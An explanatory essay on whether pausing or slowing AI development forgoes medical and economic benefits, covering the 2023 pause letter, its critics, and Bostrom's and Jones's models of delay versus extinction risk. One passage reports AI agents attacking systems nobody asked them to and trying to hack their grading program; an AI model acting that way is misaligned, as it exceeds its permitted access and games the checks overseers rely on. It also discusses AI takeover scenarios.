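# The opportunity cost of pausing or slowing AI development

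## The argument and the 2023 call for a pause

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative someone gives up by making a choice. In debates about AI, the phrase usually names an objection to pausing or slowing the development of more capable systems. People who favour a delay want time to make the technology safe. Their critics answer that a delay would also postpone the medical treatments, scientific results and economic growth that AI would have produced, and that some people would die before these arrived. The objection became common in 2023 as a reply to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in an essay the same year, and the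 philosopher Nick Bostrom later built a mathematical model of the trade-off.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a new heart drug that would prevent 4,000 deaths a year is ready for approval, but the regulator orders one more year of trials. The opportunity cost of the extra trials is the 4,000 lives the drug would have saved that year.

Whether the regulator chose badly depends on what the trials might catch. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the drug has a hidden defect, that the defect would kill 60,000 patients before doctors noticed it, and that another year of trials would certainly reveal it. The delay then saves 6,000 lives on average and loses 4,000, so it is worthwhile. If the chance of a defect is only 5 percent, the delay saves 3,000 lives on average, fewer than the 4,000 it loses. Waiting can also create new dangers. If 1,000 patients who are unwilling to wait die from counterfeit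 versions of the drug, the loss rises to 5,000, and even at a 10 percent chance of a defect the net gain falls from 2,000 lives to 1,000.

Applied to AI, the objection has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will bring large benefits.
2. A delay postpones those benefits by about its own length.
3. People who die in the meantime lose by it.
4. The safety that the delay buys is not worth that loss.

A supporter of a pause can accept the first three claims and still support one, since together they show only that a delay has some downside. The fourth is a comparison that requires estimates of how dangerous advanced AI is and how much safer a delay would make it. As in the regulator's case, a delay is worthwhile when the risk it removes outweighs the benefits it forgoes plus any risk it adds.

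That added risk is the basis of a separate objection, the backfire argument, which people often conflate with the one about lost benefits. According to this argument, a pause would make a catastrophe more likely, for instance because less careful developers would catch up while the careful ones paused. The two objections need different evidence. Estimating the lost benefits requires knowing how much good AI would do and how soon, while judging whether a pause would backfire requires predicting how companies and governments would behave under it. A pause that every country joined and obeyed would satisfy a critic who worried only about rivals catching up, but it would be the worst case for one who worried only about lost benefits, because no one would be producing them.

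### A pause, a ban and a slowdown

The loss also depends on the kind of delay proposed. For a pause of a few months, both sides can calculate in advance the most that could be lost. In the drug example, 2,000 lives would be lost in six months. The safety gained is less predictable. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the case for a "surgical" pause, timed just before developers reach dangerous AI. Research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, goes better when researchers can experiment on more advanced systems, so a six-month pause might improve safety more later than now.

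An open-ended ban has no such ceiling. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines an indefinite pause as legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market and have no fixed expiry date. It estimates a 10 to 50 percent chance of such restrictions. Delaying the heart drug by ten years would mean 40,000 deaths, and the number would rise as the delay continued. Defending a delay that long requires believing either that the danger is very large or that the benefits would not survive it.

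In a slowdown, which its advocates also call pacing, development continues at a deliberately reduced rate. Two years at half speed yield one year's progress, so the benefits end up a year late, but new systems keep arriving throughout. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants the industry to slow down but calls halting AI's advance "infeasible and undesirable".

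### The open letter

On its face, the 2023 letter proposed a short, fixed pause. It is dated 22 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly.

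The letter's main reason for a pause was that labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control", without the planning such a technology required. It asked whether people should risk a flood of propaganda, the automation of all jobs (including the fulfilling ones), nonhuman minds that might replace them, and loss of control over civilisation. It said unelected technology leaders should not make that decision. It called for labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It also called for policymakers to set up regulators, track large pools of computing power and decide who pays when AI causes harm.

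The signatories responded briefly to the objection that a pause would forgo benefits. Under their proposal, people could keep using existing systems, engineers could make those systems more accurate and reliable, and AI research in general could continue. They wanted society to "enjoy a long AI summer, not rush unprepared into a fall". These allowances considerably reduce the forgone benefits, but whatever benefits a stronger successor to GPT-4 offered its users would still arrive six months late.

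The letter is also somewhat inconsistent about how long the pause would last. It asks for at least six months, but another passage says powerful AI should be developed only once there is confidence that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, and nobody could promise that confidence within six months. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which appeared nine days after the letter's date, concedes that the governance work "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and describes the pause as a way to build political will for it. A critic could fairly ask whether to estimate the opportunity cost of a six-month delay or a much longer one.

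### How people received it

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the call for a pause, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Its opponents had little in common with one another.

Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in an online conversation in April 2023 that a pause would mean lost benefits. Ng pointed to new uses of AI in education, health care and coaching, and argued that a model better than GPT-4 would improve all of them. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he concludes that "pausing that progress seems like it would create a lot of harm". LeCun saw the proposal as "a new wave of obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press, after which, he said, the region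 became an intellectual backwater. Bill Gates and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also opposed the pause that month, according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023).

The Ottoman comparison is weak for a six-month pause, since the harm LeCun describes came from a long prohibition. He also favoured regulating products but opposed regulating research and development, because that would cut off knowledge that could make the technology better and safer. Yet in the same conversation he described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development, not research, so by his own account much of what the letter would have stopped was the kind of work he was willing to regulate.

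Ng's case against the pause rests on his forecast that human-level AI would take perhaps 30 to 50 years. He could not see how pausing for six months so early would help. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023), he wrote that a pause would "slow down valuable innovations" and "do little good". If his forecast was right, a pause would remove almost no risk, so even small forgone benefits would outweigh the gain in safety. But the same forecast implies that the forgone benefits are modest too, since six months of progress would bring better tutoring software and medical tools, not cures for the major diseases. If advanced AI is close, a pause could reduce more risk but would also forgo larger benefits, and Ng's reasoning no longer settles which is larger.

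Ng also thought the proposal unworkable. With companies and countries competing to build the technology, he said, asking labs to slow down "doesn't seem practical or implementable", and having governments force them to would be worse. Others objected that a pause by American companies would not stop foreign competitors. The investor Daniel Petre, quoted in Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023), asked, "do you really think the Chinese are going to stop?" The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for others to catch up and that nobody wins by developing a system they cannot control. It also cited the precedent of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Biologists halted experiments with it in the 1970s, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules for resuming them. Ng thought the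 Asilomar rules had been a good idea but rejected the parallel, because he considered an escaped pathogen a real danger and saw no realistic risk of an AI escaping.

The objection that a pause is unworkable does not by itself support the objection that it would sacrifice benefits, because a pause that never happens delays no benefits and adds no safety. But if some developers pause while others continue, the public loses some of the benefits and may get little safety in return.

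Other critics thought the letter worried about the wrong dangers. Its first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, whose authors objected to being cited. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). She added that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant; the institute replied that regulators could use the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy. In a joint statement, Mitchell and her co-authors Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for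 AI pause that cited their research*). The summary of *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, describes the harms of AI as "real and present" and says regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

This is also an argument about opportunity cost, but the scarce resource is political attention. These critics argued that debating hypothetical superhuman minds takes legislators' time away from discrimination and working conditions. The institute replied that the two concerns are not mutually exclusive. Unlike Ng and LeCun, these critics did not object to slowing AI companies down.

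Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superhuman AI for more than twenty years, refused to sign for the opposite reason. In an essay for TIME on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month moratorium was better than none but that the letter was "asking for too little to solve" the problem. He expected that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions would kill everyone on Earth, and thought making such a system safe could take thirty years or more. He therefore wanted the moratorium on large training runs to be "indefinite and worldwide", with governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

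On Yudkowsky's assumptions, a pause would forgo almost no benefits, because AI would kill everyone it was supposed to help. He denies the argument's first premise for any AI built soon, and the length of the delay hardly matters to him. If he could write the law freely, however, he might exempt AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, the fields expected to save most of the lives counted in the opportunity-cost argument. He would drop the exemption at once if it complicated the ban.

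### After the six months

No pause took place. Axios wrote in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that the organisers "lost that battle", and Albergotti (2023) noted in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers took up AI faster instead. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, and blamed a "race to the bottom" among them. Because nobody stopped, the episode can't show what a six-month pause would have sacrificed or how much it would have improved safety.

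The letter's political effects were easier to see, though hard to separate from those of ChatGPT's sudden popularity. By September 2023, the US Congress had held hearings on large-scale AI risks, the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, and Britain was preparing an international summit on AI safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained, "No new laws have passed." The European Parliament adopted the AI Act in March 2024.

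The request also changed. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, had once asked for a pause, but by September 2023 he was speaking to Axios of "slowing down" AI. Two years later the institute went further than the 2023 letter and called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and "strong public buy-in". About 134,000 people have signed that statement, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The proposed ban has no end date, so people could lose much more from it than from a six-month pause. But it covers only superintelligence, so the loss depends on how many of the hoped-for benefits weaker systems could deliver.

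By late 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

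## What a delay would forgo, and how the lives are counted

In June 2023, less than three months after the open letter, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He expects AI to improve everything that human intelligence has already improved, because AI can augment that intelligence. He cites decades of social science linking higher intelligence to better results in almost everything, from school and work to health and longevity. He also credits human intelligence with raising living standards about 10,000-fold over 4,000 years.

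He promises every child a tireless tutor and every scientist, doctor and engineer an AI collaborator. Productivity would grow much faster, there would be many more new medicines, and people could attempt things that are now impossible, "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel". He writes that progress will accelerate very quickly "if we let it".

Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated a copy of the essay, objected that Andreessen lists the successes of human intelligence but never mentions the weapons it produced. If AI amplifies whatever people do with their intelligence, it amplifies weapons research along with medicine, so a delay forgoes only the benefits minus the harms. Andreessen accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but he thinks existing laws and defensive uses of AI can deal with them.

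He dismisses the idea that AI might decide to kill everyone as a "category error". He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also calls the fear unscientific, arguing that the people who hold it cannot say what would prove them wrong. If he is right, there is no extinction risk for a pause to reduce, and almost any loss of benefits would be enough reason not to pause.

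The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied a week later in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023). He called it obviously false that "you will completely control any system you build", and thought a hacker like Andreessen should know that. Software often does things its programmers never intended, and it does not have to be alive to do so. Later events favour Patel. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the incident was far less serious than extinction, but it is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's assurance that people control AI because it is only code.

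Andreessen also stands to gain from fast development. AI is central to many of the start-ups he invests in (Guzman, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*, 2023), and he sits on the board of Meta (Axios, *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023). He is open about his investments, and ends the essay by saying that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI builders as they can. Yet he tells readers to discount what AI safety researchers say because they "are paid to be doomers". By that standard, readers should discount his essay too. He adds, more defensibly, that questioning people's motives does not settle whether they are right.

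Dario Amodei is just as optimistic about medicine, although he wants AI companies to slow down. In September 2026 he repeated his belief that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Amodei runs an AI company, which gives him reason to talk up the technology, but his position shows that a person can expect enormous benefits from it, feel the loss from delay personally, and still favour a slower pace.

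### Counting the deaths

Estimates of the loss usually start from the world's death rate. About 170,000 people die every day, a figure Bostrom (2026) uses, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would have prevented all those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 620 million more deaths.

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum in favour of accelerating AI, gives a higher figure. He estimates that setting back major medical discoveries by a decade could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people alive today. A billion deaths in ten years would be about 274,000 a day, some 60 percent more than now. Annual deaths will rise as the world's population grows and ages, so the gap would be smaller for a decade well in the future, but a billion is more than the number of people who would die of all causes in a decade beginning soon.

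Even 620 million is an upper limit. It is the right figure only if nearly every cause of death becomes curable, treatment reaches everyone as soon as it exists, and each year of delay in AI sets medicine back by a full year.

Amodei's optimistic forecast covers "most major diseases", but not accidents, violence, rarer illnesses or an end to ageing. Andreessen expects AI to prevent some of these other deaths too, including those from car crashes and wartime friendly fire. But curing one disease usually only postpones death. If a new drug saves an 85-year-old man from heart failure, he may die of cancer the following year, in which case delaying the drug would have deprived him of one year of life. Counting hundreds of millions of deaths, each as the loss of a long further life, requires assuming that AI will also cure the cancer and eventually slow or reverse ageing.

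Treatments also reach people slowly. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although antibiotics cure most cases. Andreessen expects AI to spread quickly because companies make the most money by selling to everyone on Earth. That incentive has worked well for mobile phones and search engines, but medicine also needs clinics, trained staff and somebody to pay for them. In the same essay, he names health care as one of the sectors most resistant to new technology. If he is right about that, many patients will wait years for an AI-discovered cure whether or not anyone pauses AI.

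The hardest part of the estimate to judge is how much a year's delay in AI would delay medicine. Under a pause like the one proposed in the 2023 letter, researchers could keep using existing models to look for drugs. A government could also exempt tools that work only on biology, which even Eliezer Yudkowsky was willing to consider. A pause would not hold up drugs that AI had helped find and that were already in clinical trials, because those trials take years whether or not anyone trains a larger model.

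Delaying a drug's discovery can delay treatment even when trials are slow. Suppose AI would find a drug in 2028 and trials take four years, so that patients get it in 2032. If a pause moves the discovery to 2029, patients get the drug in 2033. Trials absorb the delay only if hospitals lack the capacity to test drugs as they are discovered. If hospitals can test 20 candidate drugs a year and 100 are already waiting, finding the next one a year later would not affect patients for some time, unless it is much better than those in the queue.

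The delay could also last longer than the pause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong (wolajacy, 2026), argues that recent progress has depended on rapidly growing investment, that investors are easily scared off, and that their funding would be difficult to restart once it stopped. A pause would then probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period of low funding in which progress came only from gradual improvements in computer chips. On this view, a one-year pause might delay medical progress by several years. This prediction about investors fits an open-ended halt much better than a slowdown in which companies keep releasing and selling new products.

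A more careful count would multiply the 62 million by a fraction for each of these doubts. Suppose AI could prevent half of all deaths, treatment reached half of the people who needed it, and half of the medical progress depended on the systems that a pause would stop. Each year of delay would then lose about 7.8 million lives, an eighth of the original figure. Nobody knows the true fractions, and someone who expects AI to end ageing soon would choose much higher ones. But even the lower figure is more than 21,000 deaths a day, so the objection remains after the count is corrected.

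### How far AI could speed up science and growth

Andreessen's promises about science were forecasts, but by September 2026 AI was speeding up research on AI itself. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If AI sped up biology in the same way, a year of delay would forgo much more than a year of medical progress at the old pace.

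Medicine is harder to speed up than software, however. Developers can test a new program by running it, but a drug that works in a dish may not help patients, or may harm them, and researchers need years of trials to find out. So the acceleration Amodei describes is evidence that AI can contribute to research, but only weak evidence about when its discoveries will start to save lives.

Andreessen argues that AI would also speed up economic growth. Companies would produce more with less, so prices would fall and customers would have money left over to spend on other things. That spending would create new industries and jobs, and wages would rise because each worker would produce more. He thinks the result could be the most dramatic economic boom in history. Barnett goes further in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, writing that simple growth models predict the economy would grow at least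 ten times faster if AI could replace human labour. AI would then be the source of nearly all growth, and he compares pausing it today to pausing electricity in 1880.

The comparison works best as an argument against a total ban. A pause on more capable systems would be closer to forbidding larger power stations while the existing ones kept running and engineers went on inventing light bulbs and motors. One commenter on Barnett's post made roughly this point. He expected the economy to grow by well over 5 percent a year even if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving at its 2027 level, because businesses would keep adapting it to tasks such as robotics. Barnett was very sceptical. He answered that most pause proposals would limit the supply of advanced chips, which robot developers also need, so progress in robotics would slow too.

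The commenter expected robots to replace at least 10 percent of manual labour by 2030, even if a pause began by 2027. Barnett was confident that they would not, with or without a pause. This view weakens his case against a short pause. If robots will do little manual work by 2030 anyway, a one-year pause before then forgoes little of that growth at first, although it may delay a later boom by a year.

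Businesses also need time to make use of a technology they already have. Factories took decades to reorganise themselves around electric motors, and electricity's effect on output was hard to see in the early years. A short pause might therefore forgo less growth than Andreessen's essay implies, because companies could spend it catching up with existing AI. During a ten-year pause, they would be more likely to run out of improvements to make.

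### Is a delay a harm?

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), Andreessen made explicit the moral claim behind the death count. He wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and called deaths that the prevented AI could have averted "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) asked in response whether anyone was seriously calling for a deceleration of AI in science and medicine. The question was fair with regard to the open letter, which did not oppose medical research. But a pause on general systems would slow medicine too if researchers came to depend on those systems to find drugs.

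The usual reply is that withholding a benefit differs from doing harm. A scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure has not harmed the patients who die that year, and neither has an official who turned down her grant application. A factory owner whose chemicals give people cancer has harmed them. Patients can sue the factory owner but not the scientist, and most people would say that the disease killed the patients she would have cured. On this view, a government that slows AI leaves some people without a treatment that nobody had yet invented and that nobody had a right to.

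Barnett argues that a cancer patient still dies if somebody prevents the cure from arriving in time, and that calling the loss a "foregone benefit" does not change this. He also thinks the retired scientist is the wrong comparison, because a pause uses force. He compares a government that forbids companies to develop life-saving technology to someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head, which harms the patient on the table. One can answer that a patient already in surgery has a claim on that surgeon, while a future patient has no such claim on a drug that does not exist. But Barnett is right that stopping someone who is willing to save a life is worse than choosing not to save it yourself.

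His example leaves out danger to other people. An operation puts only the patient at risk, and the patient has usually agreed to it. If it also had some chance of killing everyone in the hospital, few would blame the person who stopped it until the surgeon had made it safe. The regulator who delayed the heart drug faced a milder version of this choice, and hardly anyone would call that delay murder, because the extra trials protected other patients. Every such delay would be murder by Andreessen's standard, even one that saves more people than die because of it.

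Calling a delay a harm rather than a forgone benefit changes how much its supporters have to prove. If it is a harm, they need an especially strong justification, as they would for any policy that kills, whereas for a forgone benefit they need only show that the safety gained is worth more. The same number of people die during the delay under either description, and the danger of not delaying still has to be estimated. Barnett accepts this, and says that his own case for acceleration depends in large part on the risk being low.

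## Weighing deaths from delay against the risk of extinction

Twenty years before the call for a pause, Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) compared what humanity would lose by delaying the settlement of space with what it would lose by going extinct. The cluster of galaxies that includes ours has roughly 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, humanity loses more than 10 trillion possible lives for every second of delay.

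Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay removes only a small fraction of the future, while extinction removes all of it. If the future would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of it, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. He therefore wrote that reducing the risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

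This is the impersonal view, on which possible future people count, including those who will exist only if we make certain choices. On a person-affecting view, only the effects on people who already exist count, so a 10-million-year delay would be absurd because they would all die before it ended. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view has to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age before the benefits arrive.

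Matthew Barnett thinks the 10-million-year figure rests on four doubtful assumptions:

- Two galaxies full of people are worth twice as much as one.
- Replacing everyone alive with equally happy strangers would be no great loss.
- A good life in the distant future counts for as much as one today.
- The civilisation that eventually spreads through space will be just as good after a long delay.

He finds the last one especially weak, and asks why anyone should worry so much about giving AI the right values if human values can drift for a million years without making the future worse.

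Drift is a much smaller problem for a ten-year delay than for a million-year one. The assumption about distant lives matters more. If we discount the future by a steady 1 percent a year, the next billion years count only as much as one century would without discounting, and extinction no longer far outweighs everything else. Many philosophers reject such discounting because it gives suffering less weight merely for happening later.

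In 2025 Barnett raised a different objection, that AIs that killed everyone might settle the galaxies themselves, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to do so. If those AIs were conscious and had good lives, much of the value in Bostrom's calculation would survive. Barnett thinks people who treat an AI takeover as the loss of all future value are usually favouring their own species. One critic answered that AIs would probably not care about the things humans value. Barnett replied that this judges the future by human values, which is the assumption he was challenging. He thinks nobody has good evidence about whether an AI civilisation would be worth more or less than a human one, so we should suspend judgement.

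Barnett's argument removes this reason for delay only if an AI civilisation would be worth about as much, on average, as a human one. If it would be worth half as much, a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of takeover would still justify a delay of 5 million years. Barnett agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time. But he thinks that, unless those people consider the risk high, they have good reason to want AI soon because it might save their lives.

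### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what would be best for existing people. He compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent. When a reader objected to the 97 percent figure, Bostrom answered that calling such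 a risk "acceptable" would be misleading, because this first model ignores too much.

One thing it ignores is the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. His second model finds the wait that gives existing people the most years of life on average:

t* = (1/r) ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

Here t* is the best wait in years, p0 is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone, and ln is the natural logarithm. The current yearly death rate is m0 = 1/40, and the rate after a successful launch is m1 = 1/1400. The rate of safety progress is r = −ln(1 − g), where g is the share of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes, so progress of 10 percent a year gives r = 0.105. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once.

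The formula compares the gain from waiting another year with the loss. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year. One more year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, to 45 percent. During that year 2.5 percent of people die, but half of them would have died in a launch anyway, so the loss is about 1.25 points and waiting is clearly worthwhile. As the risk falls, each year of work removes less of it, and the gain equals the loss when the risk reaches (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), or 18.6 percent.

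In the model, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to nearly one in five. If the risk starts at 50 percent, reaching that level takes 9.4 years, and about a fifth of the people now alive die in the meantime. If it starts at 20 percent, the wait is about eight months.

If only people alive today count, launching AI can be worthwhile despite a high risk of extinction, because waiting longer would save too few of them. With a starting risk of 50 percent, launching immediately would give them 700 more years of life on average, and launching after 9.4 years would give them about 910. Waiting 30 years would cut the risk to about 2 percent, but more than half of them would have died by then, and the average would fall to about 670. Someone who also counted future generations would much prefer the 30-year wait.

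Faster safety progress makes the result less alarming. If the risk starts at 50 percent and halves with each year of work, the best wait is 3.9 years, which lowers the risk at launch to 3.4 percent. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, waiting achieves so little that the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, at a risk of 50 percent.

According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty to postpone superintelligence, many experts think there is around a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction. Under Bostrom's formula, a 10 percent starting risk justifies any delay only if a year of safety work removes at least about a fifth of the remaining risk.

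### Changing the assumptions

Bostrom then adds other things people might care about. The table shows how long it is best to wait under his formulas when safety progress is 10 percent a year.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Same discounting, and life is twice as good after a launch | No wait | 6.7 years |
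| Same again, with moderate risk aversion | About 1 year | About 8.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait before a launch because it shrinks the value of the later centuries of life that a launch might bring but barely reduces the weight of dying soon. If life after a launch would be much better, impatience also makes people want that life sooner, which shortens the wait. Risk aversion here means that people value the first extra decades of life more than later ones, which makes them less willing to gamble the years they already have.

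Giving priority to the worst off usually favours an earlier launch. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose, and many of them may not live long enough to benefit from a later one. The opposite follows if life beyond about 70 adds little, because the young then have much more to lose than the old. Bostrom rejects that idea, partly because old people seem to reject it too. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

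In a more complicated model, Bostrom divides the wait into the years before anyone can build AGI (AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work) and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He assumes that safety work speeds up sharply once researchers can test the actual system, then slows after they have solved the easier problems. Under these assumptions, the best pause comes after AGI exists and often lasts a few months or a few years. In some cases, it is even worth hurrying to build AGI so that the faster safety work can start sooner.

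If researchers can also test how dangerous the system is, the best plan is to launch early if it keeps passing the tests and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a real pause could go wrong.

### Wealth and longer life

The economist Charles Jones had already studied a similar trade-off, but he began with economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), he supposes that advanced AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year that people use it, and he asks how long they should keep using it.

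How much extinction risk is worth accepting depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of a person's spending adds the same amount of wellbeing. People with those preferences would use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction, or about 1 percent a year. If the risk were 2 percent a year, they would not use the AI at all.

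Under another common assumption, the benefit of extra money fades faster and wellbeing has an upper limit. People would then stop after 4.5 years, when they were 57 percent richer and had run a 4 percent total risk of extinction. They already value a year of life at about six times what they spend in a year, and that value rises as they grow richer, so further growth soon stops being worth the risk.

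Jones also considers a single decision to adopt AI, with a single risk of extinction. Under the assumption that the benefits of extra wealth fade faster, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for growth of 10 percent a year. Even infinite wealth raises the limit only to 7.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit for the same growth rises to 29 percent, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra money does.

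The economic boom Andreessen promises is therefore a weak reason to risk extinction, at least for people who are already well off. The new medicines he promises would be a much stronger reason if they greatly lengthened lives. Jones adds that poorer people might reasonably accept more risk for growth, because extra money benefits them more.

Jones counts people who are not yet born. In one example with no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan eventually doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept a 50 percent risk of extinction to achieve it. Jones is comparing AI now with no AI ever, so this result doesn't contradict Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". If people can wait and still get the longer lives later, the delay loses only a small part of a long future, as Bostrom argued.

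Jones's paper leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer, and he acknowledges that a delay may be best while the risk can still fall. Tom Houlden (2024) added this possibility in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, and under corrected code released in 2025, a pause is optimal in some cases. According to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones says his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

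### Objections to Bostrom's model

Many readers of Bostrom's paper objected that it leaves out future people. He replied that he treats the person-affecting view as only one member of a "moral parliament", in which he gives weight to several ethical theories, and had planned a separate analysis from the impersonal view. This approach is reasonable, but the paper's abstract opens by stating without qualification that superintelligence is like risky surgery, and a reader could easily take this as his overall verdict.

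One commenter tested how much it matters to leave out future generations by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for them. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, even this modest concern for the future roughly doubles the recommended wait, from 9.4 years to about 19.6, and lowers the risk at launch from 18.6 percent to about 6.3 percent.

Existing people do have such concerns. Bostrom discusses people's feelings for their families and concludes that they roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This leaves out people's wish for humanity to continue. A critic expected politicians to call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Bostrom answered that governments spend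 much more on current citizens than on future generations. They do, but they could still care about future people to some degree.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a study of how extinction risk affects people's patience, points out that people who aren't purely selfish can partly protect themselves against their own mortality by having children, but that this doesn't protect them against extinction. The models of Bostrom and Jones don't account for this difference. In both, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, although in the second case the survivors could rebuild. Jones notes that many people would judge the two differently, and that doing so could lead to more cautious limits.

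Raising the assumed lifespan from 1,400 years to a million would shorten the best wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1, because 1,400 years already makes almost all of life's value depend on surviving the launch. A commenter who called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary had thought that a million years would make the model recommend an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. A much shorter extension changes the result far more. If success added only 20 years of life, the best wait would be 19.5 years with an initial risk of 50 percent and 10.8 years with an initial risk of 20 percent. Short waits therefore depend on AI defeating ageing, and curing some major diseases would not be enough.

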